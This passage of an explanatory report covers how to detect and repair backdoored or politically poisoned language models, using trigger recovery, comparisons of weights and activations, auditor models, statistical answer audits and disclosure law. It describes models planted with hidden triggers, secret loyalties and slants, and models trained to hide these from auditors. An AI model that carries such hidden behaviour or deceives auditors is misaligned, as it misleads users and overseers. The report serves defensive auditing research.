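A recovered trigger may reveal little about what the attacker wanted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that most of the strings its search found were gibberish with little or no connection to the original triggers, yet they produced harmful answers almost as often as the originals. Such a string is evidence of a backdoor, but a developer investigating political poisoning would also need to know whether the real trigger was, for example, a minister's name.

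A backdoor's trigger may be a topic or a style of writing rather than a specific string. *Lethe* (2025) describes such backdoors, which it confusingly calls "triggerless". A scanner that looks for strings could miss a model that changes its answers whenever the question is about immigration, however the user words it.

### Comparing a model with another version

A developer can also compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests whether the changes differ from those in clean models. The first version of the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because the researchers had trained those two with smaller adjustments at each step, which shows that an ordinary change in training can look like tampering. After they corrected for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all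 50 backdoored models. However, they based the threshold for one model family on a single clean model.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared internal activity, the numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer. They did not need the suspect model's exact earlier version. Instead, they took a clean public model and trained it to copy the suspect's activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, which ordinary prompts do not activate. The researchers then gave both models 518 groups of prompts on a wide range of subjects and scored each prompt x by

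score(x) = Σ [1 − similarity of the two models' activity on x]

where the sum covers the layers of the network. A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by users who were obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, so an auditor could have noticed the subject without guessing the exact trigger. All eight backdoored models reacted measurably to their own triggers. The weakest reaction, seven standard deviations above normal, came from a model that favoured redistribution when a user claimed a connection to the federal government and asked for a policy position. The strongest reaction was more than 200 standard deviations above normal. The method ranks prompts for a human to inspect and does not declare a model poisoned, so its results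 include no false-alarm rate comparable to the Microsoft scanner's.

Other tests monitor a model's internal activity while it is in use. Researchers usually score these tests by the probability that a prompt containing the trigger looks more suspicious than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method scored above 0.94 on a well-learned backdoor with a fixed trigger. When the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, two older methods did little better than chance, while the paper's own method was almost perfect. A backdoor that responded to a user's apparent politics would resemble this harder case, and monitoring would catch it only when a user who appeared to hold the targeted views asked a question.

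Retraining may also expose a hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that retrains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. The method exposed hidden behaviours in controlled settings without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers have yet to compare it with other audits.

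### Interviews by another model

Developers can have one language model question another. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, with one correct guess counting as success.

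Claude succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation. The most effective additional tool, which gave the suspect model many varied pieces of text to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

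These figures overstate the auditor's ability, because it had ten guesses and knew that every model was hiding something. The benchmark contains no clean models, so it cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly accuse one. One tool, intended to make the audited model more honest, often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%.

Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew about the model's secret loyalty. They tried five ways of getting the model to reveal it, including asking directly and writing the start of the model's answer.

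| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the conditions | 17% |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers. When the researchers diluted the poisoned data to 12.5% of the training set or less, no method did better than about 3%, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

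They also gave an automated auditor the name and the conditions. It drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But an untrained copy of the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, so even a fully informed auditor might flag a clean model as poisoned.

Draganov and colleagues had a similar problem with false alarms. When they asked models about their preferences, a judging model flagged every test of a model with the standard form of the planted preference, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the planted preference depended on a trigger.

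### Why a political slant is harder to find

Developers can recognise gibberish on sight and run suspicious code to see what it does, but they have no equivalent test for a political slant. Every planted document could be an accurate report of a crime committed by an immigrant, and the slant would come from thousands of such reports and few about anything else immigrants do. Counting documents by subject and viewpoint might reveal the imbalance, but developers would then have to decide what balance the training set should have.

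Comparing models has a similar difficulty, because there is no model that everyone accepts as neutral. If a comparison showed that fine-tuning moved a model's answers on abortion to the right, some people would call that a bias and others would say it corrected an earlier bias.

Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison may not detect a slant that needs no trigger. Such a slant would affect answers to ordinary prompts, so the clean model would learn it while copying the suspect, and the difference between the two would disappear. The researchers say their method does not cover behaviour without a narrow trigger.

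They did test two Chinese models for political censorship. Sensitive questions about China stood out by five standard deviations in Qwen2.5 but by less than one in DeepSeek, which is within normal variation. The comparison also could not show whether anyone had intended the behaviour. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests auditing techniques on Chinese models because researchers do not have to plant the censorship themselves. But censorship is probably easier to confirm than a slant, because an auditor can check whether a model is withholding a known fact.

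None of these detection tests measured whether a model's answers were divisive. The most political ones looked for loyalty to a politician, a preference for one country's interests or a liking for a target. A developer worried about division could compare how much contempt a model's answers show for each party's voters before and after fine-tuning. An increase for either party's voters would be a reason to investigate, even if the original model was not neutral.

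### Repairing a poisoned model

The best repair depends on when the poison entered and whether the developer can identify it. If it entered during fine-tuning, the developer can remove the bad examples and repeat that stage from a saved copy of the pretrained model. If it entered during pretraining, they would need a copy saved before the model was trained on any of it, and such a copy may not exist if the planted pages were scattered throughout the data.

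Someone who has downloaded an open model usually has neither the training data nor an earlier copy of the model. AI News reports that Microsoft's scanner does not repair the models it flags, so the main option is to discard them. Discarding a model is a small loss when there are many free alternatives, but a large one for a company that has spent months training its own.

Researchers are also trying to remove backdoors from a model's weights. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* proposes cutting out the parts of the network that a backdoor depends on. Those parts can be hard to find. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a backdoor that made models switch from English to French or German. Some patterns of internal activity identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while turning off other patterns suppressed the switch.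 A developer who has found a reliable sign of a backdoor may therefore still have to find the parts that cause the behavior.

Further training can appear to succeed while leaving the backdoor in place. Microsoft notes that in earlier work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Lamerton and Roger write that training a model against bad behaviour can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. So developers need to test the retrained model with the original trigger, if they know it.

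Adding balanced examples is a more promising way to repair a slant that has no trigger. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, this removed most of the planted slant against Joe Biden, but the developer has to decide which answers are balanced.

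## Telling poisoning from ordinary bias by a system's answers

Journalists, academics and most regulators cannot inspect a commercial model's training data or weights, so they have to look for poisoning in its answers. One slanted answer is weak evidence of poisoning, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If an unpoisoned chatbot blames immigrants in 5% of its answers to a question about high rents, someone who asks that question 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such answer, and a screenshot of it would look just like one from a poisoned model.

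Suppose poisoning raises a model's rate of slanted answers from 5% to 8%. A slanted answer is then 1.6 times as likely from a poisoned model as from a clean one. An auditor who put the chance of poisoning at 1% should raise it only to about 1.6% after seeing one slanted answer. With many answers, the auditor can show that the rate has risen, but planted text is only one of several possible reasons for the rise.

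### Ruling out other explanations

If someone began publishing thousands of pages in March 2026 that blame immigrants for high rents, an auditor who wanted to know whether a chatbot had learned from them would first need questions that people really ask. Waight and colleagues took some of their questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Greene and Shapiro's generated questions can cover recent events more easily but do not show how often people ask about them. A random sample of real questions about rents would rule out the auditor's wording as the cause of answers that blame immigrants.

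The auditor then compares two versions of the chatbot's model, one whose training data ends before March 2026 and one whose data ends later. If the older version already has the slant, the pages did not cause it. But the newer version will differ in other ways too. Its developer may have made it more willing to take sides on everything, for example. The auditor therefore also asks about a control subject, which is equally contested but does not appear in the planted pages, and calculates

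effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

where T is the share of slanted answers on the target subject and C is the share on the control subject. If T rises from 5% to 8% and C from 5% to 6%, the effect is 2 percentage points. The control subject should not be too similar to the target, because a planted slant can spread to related subjects and the subtraction would then hide part of it.

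This comparison cannot rule out real events as the cause. If rents rose sharply in 2026 and newspapers blamed immigration, the newer model would have learned from genuine articles as well. Testing several older versions would at least show whether the rate was already rising. Companies retire old models, so auditors need to collect answers regularly while the models are available, or use open models, which anyone can keep. Greene and Shapiro designed their system to be run often, and are using it with Doublethink Lab to measure how often models repeat narratives linked to the Chinese Communist Party during Taiwan's election.

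These tests should all be run with web search off, to rule out retrieval poisoning. If the slant appears only with search on, the auditor should look at the pages the chatbot fetched. Even with search off, the pre-prompt could be the cause, as it was when Grok brought up "white genocide". To check this, the auditor can run an open model without a pre-prompt. For a commercial model, the auditor can compare the consumer chatbot with the version sold to programmers, which may have different instructions.

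Testing other companies' models helps separate one developer's choices from changes in the web as a whole. If only one company's model shifted its answers, its fine-tuning becomes a more likely cause. If all the models did, the planted pages and genuine news both remain possible causes, because many developers train on the same web archives.

Comparing answers across languages also provides evidence. If all the planted pages were in German, the rise should be largest in German, whereas an equal rise in every language would suggest a decision by the developer. This evidence is weaker than that from the other comparisons, because Waight and colleagues found that training on Chinese text also changed a model's answers in other languages.

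None of the audits described earlier made all of these comparisons. An audit that did could show that a slant on the targeted subject entered a model's weights between two dates, which is about as close to identifying poisoning as anyone can get from answers alone.

### How many answers an audit needs

Small differences need large samples. The standard formula for comparing two rates is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

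where n is the number of independent answers in each condition, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, an auditor needs about 1,060 answers from each version of the model.

Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent. If the auditor collects m answers to each question and the correlation between them is ρ, the total must grow by a factor of

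1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5 and the total rises to about 5,800.

| Answers per question | Questions needed | Total answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| 5 | 630 | 3,170 |
| 10 | 580 | 5,800 |
| 50 | 540 | 26,900 |

Repeating each question more than about ten times is therefore almost pointless. At this correlation, an auditor needs more than 500 different questions no matter how often each one is repeated. The 104 Copilot answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected, eight for each of 13 questions, would provide only about as much information as 23 independent answers.

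Adding a control subject further increases the number of answers needed, because chance affects four rates instead of two. If the control rate stays at 5%, the auditor needs about 1,880 independent answers in each of the four conditions. An auditor who tests 20 subjects should also expect about one false alarm even if nobody has poisoned anything. Lowering the false-alarm limit for each subject to 0.25% would solve this, but would roughly double the answers needed for each comparison.

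Asking both versions of the model the same questions would reduce these numbers, because the auditor could compare the two versions' answers to each question. The size of the reduction depends on how consistently a question produces slanted answers, which the auditor could estimate in a small trial.

### Answers that are uniform and unusual

An auditor may not have an older version of the model for comparison. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the model with other companies' models. Their method looks for answers that vary unusually little within one model and differ from those of its peers. A model with a planted opinion should keep repeating it, while unpoisoned models should answer differently.

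The researchers prepared 360 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including vaccination, immigration and Tesla, and put each one to five models six times. GPT-4o-mini then grouped answers that meant the same thing. They measured how varied a model's six answers were by their entropy,

H = −Σ P × log P

where P is the share of the answers in each group. The entropy is 0 if all six answers are in one group and 0.45 if one differs from the other five. The cut-off was 0.3, so a model counted as uniform only when all six answers agreed.

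Next, the researchers compared the model's main answer with those of the other four. They flagged the case if at least 60% of these peers disagreed, which in practice means three of the four, and ranked the flagged cases from 0 to 100 by

suspicion = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence is 100 when the entropy is 0. Divergence depends on how many peers disagree and how strongly. The paper's main results list cases that scored 85 or more.

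To test the method on known cases of poisoning, Min and colleagues fine-tuned four of the models on 100 negative answers about an unnamed celebrity and 100 ordinary answers on other subjects. Between 73% and 88% of the poisoned models' answers about him were negative. The method flagged between 71.4% and 100% of the questions about him, depending on the model.

This was a fairly easy test, since half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. In another test, on one model, the method still worked when a quarter was poisoned, but even that is far more than an outsider could normally supply. The detection rates may also come from very few questions. A rate of 71.4% matches five out of seven, but it doesn't match any whole number out of the study's 30 questions about the celebrity.

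The method also produced 12 high-suspicion flags in the original five models, which had no known poisoning. GPT-4o's answers repeatedly included the claim that a cautious approach to climate change would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, while the other models' answers included trade-offs. Mistral's model answered that there were no valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccination. The method also flagged its consistently positive account of how Tesla handles the safety of its driver-assistance system.

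If all 12 flags were false alarms, the method wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 1,800 combinations of model and question. But an auditor who treated any flag as a sign of poisoning would have suspected four of the five models. One flag was for Llama 3.1's negative answers about the same celebrity, before the researchers had planted anything. Its score was 85.0, close to the average of 87.5 for flagged questions in the poisoned version. The number of flags separated the clean and poisoned versions better than the score did.

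Min and colleagues say a flag is a reason for human review, not evidence of an attack or of anyone's intent. Their abstract calls the unusual answers recurrent in nine of the 12 topics, but five of those nine had only one flagged case at the standard settings.

Unlike tests for rare trigger words, the method can detect an opinion that appears whenever a common topic comes up, if that topic is on its list. But it would miss many plausible cases of political poisoning. If planted pages reached every company's training data, all the models might shift together and none would look unusual. The method also misses a slant that appears only some of the time. Yan and colleagues' poisoned model gave negative answers about Joe Biden 44.5% of the time. At that rate, if the answers were independent, all six answers to a question would be negative less than 1% of the time.

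### A direct measure of divisiveness

An auditor could measure divisiveness directly by posing as users from two opposing groups, asking a chatbot the same question as each, and scoring how far apart the answers are and how hostile each is to the other group. This is a proposed method, not an established one, though studies have tested parts of it. Timoneda measured how far answers about abortion changed with the user's politics, and *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* measured models' hostility to the other side.

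The simulated users would reveal their politics through small talk, as Timoneda's did, and then ask an identical question, such as whether immigration is to blame for high rents. Raters would place each answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (entirely). The distance is

D = |average score of answers to group A − average score of answers to group B|

Two sets of answers to the same group would also differ a little by chance, so the auditor should measure that difference and subtract it from D.

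The raters would separately record whether each answer showed contempt for members of the other group. An answer would count if it said a party's voters do not care who becomes homeless, but not if it only criticised the party's housing policy. Quoted insults should count too. Since people may overlook insults to their opponents, each group should supply half the raters.

One score can change without the other. Suppose answers average 4.8 for left-wing users and 5.6 for right-wing users in both the older and newer versions of a model, but the share of hostile answers rises from 2% to 8%. A measure of political lean would show no change, even though the answers had become four times as likely to insult the other side. If D rose but hostility did not, the groups would be receiving different accounts of the same issue, which could contribute to fragmentation.

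The auditor should report hostility separately for each group, because an attacker might target only one. Researchers would still need to test whether readers of high-scoring answers come to feel colder towards the other group.

### Hidden triggers and unknown culprits

Even a large audit can miss triggered poisoning. If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 real questions on a subject, a random sample of 580 questions has only about a 6% chance of including it. A single triggered answer would not noticeably change the overall rate, so the auditor would probably dismiss it as an oddity. Common triggers are easier to find. If the trigger were a minister's name, an auditor could compare answers to questions that mention the minister with answers to otherwise identical questions about a colleague. Asking questions as users with different politics could also expose a trigger that depends on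 the user's apparent views, but only if the auditor simulates a user whose views activate it.

Even if an audit proves that a model learned a slant from certain pages, it does not identify who published them or why. Distinctive phrases can link answers to a body of text, but anyone can copy them. A model that repeats the Pravda network's wording may have learned it from a source the network copied, and a rival could imitate a government's style to get that government blamed. Contracts, payments and website registrations, which audits don't produce, are better evidence of responsibility.

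### What the law lets outsiders see

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which could help auditors. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*. Developers that do not comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

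The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the European Commission will not audit the training content, so a regulator could accept a summary without checking whether the data had been poisoned.

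The summaries published so far give auditors little useful information. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an ongoing review by AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, has found 80 summaries and lists 46 more models that appear to need one. It grades each summary from A+ to F. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both received a D+ for usefulness, while several smaller European developers received an A+.

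AIAL's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the official template calls for them. Most said they used Common Crawl without saying which release. An investigation into poisoning would need these missing details most. If developers named the release, researchers could search it for a propaganda network's pages, though they still wouldn't know whether those pages had passed the developers' filters.

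The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of search engines. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to elections (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

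From then on, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), researchers vetted by regulators will be able to request ChatGPT's internal data to study risks to society, and others will be able to collect whatever is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. For an audit of poisoning, the most useful data would be a sample of real questions and the sources that ChatGPT cited in its answers.

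It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission designated it as a search engine, but many conversations do not involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, and that the assessment could extend to training data, but neither point is settled.

Companies may also interpret their duties narrowly. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the law nor its detailed rules on researcher access define "data", and that companies tend to limit it to aggregated, anonymised datasets. An auditor could not use monthly totals, for example, to check individual answers. Enforcement can also be slow. The Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access only in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's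 *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

A US executive order of July 2025 requires the models that the federal government buys to be truthful and politically neutral. It forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments in them unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. This ban applies to developers' own choices, so it would not clearly cover a slant that an outsider planted without the developer's knowledge.

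*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must request basic documents from the vendor, such as a summary of the model's training and tests. They can also ask for details of the pre-prompt and any training done abroad, and for the results of bias tests, including tests that use paired political questions. The memo does not require anyone to publish this information. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

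Agencies now apply the policy differently. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, introduced a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause largely drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to keep answers accurate and objective. The Pentagon issued guidance the next day that keeps the original principles, states that compliance is mandatory, and supplies template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

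The General Services Administration's clause also lets the government run its own automated tests for bias. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that makes a model's answers materially more biased. An auditor could use such a notice to decide when to compare the old and new versions, but contractors don't have to send it to anyone outside the government.
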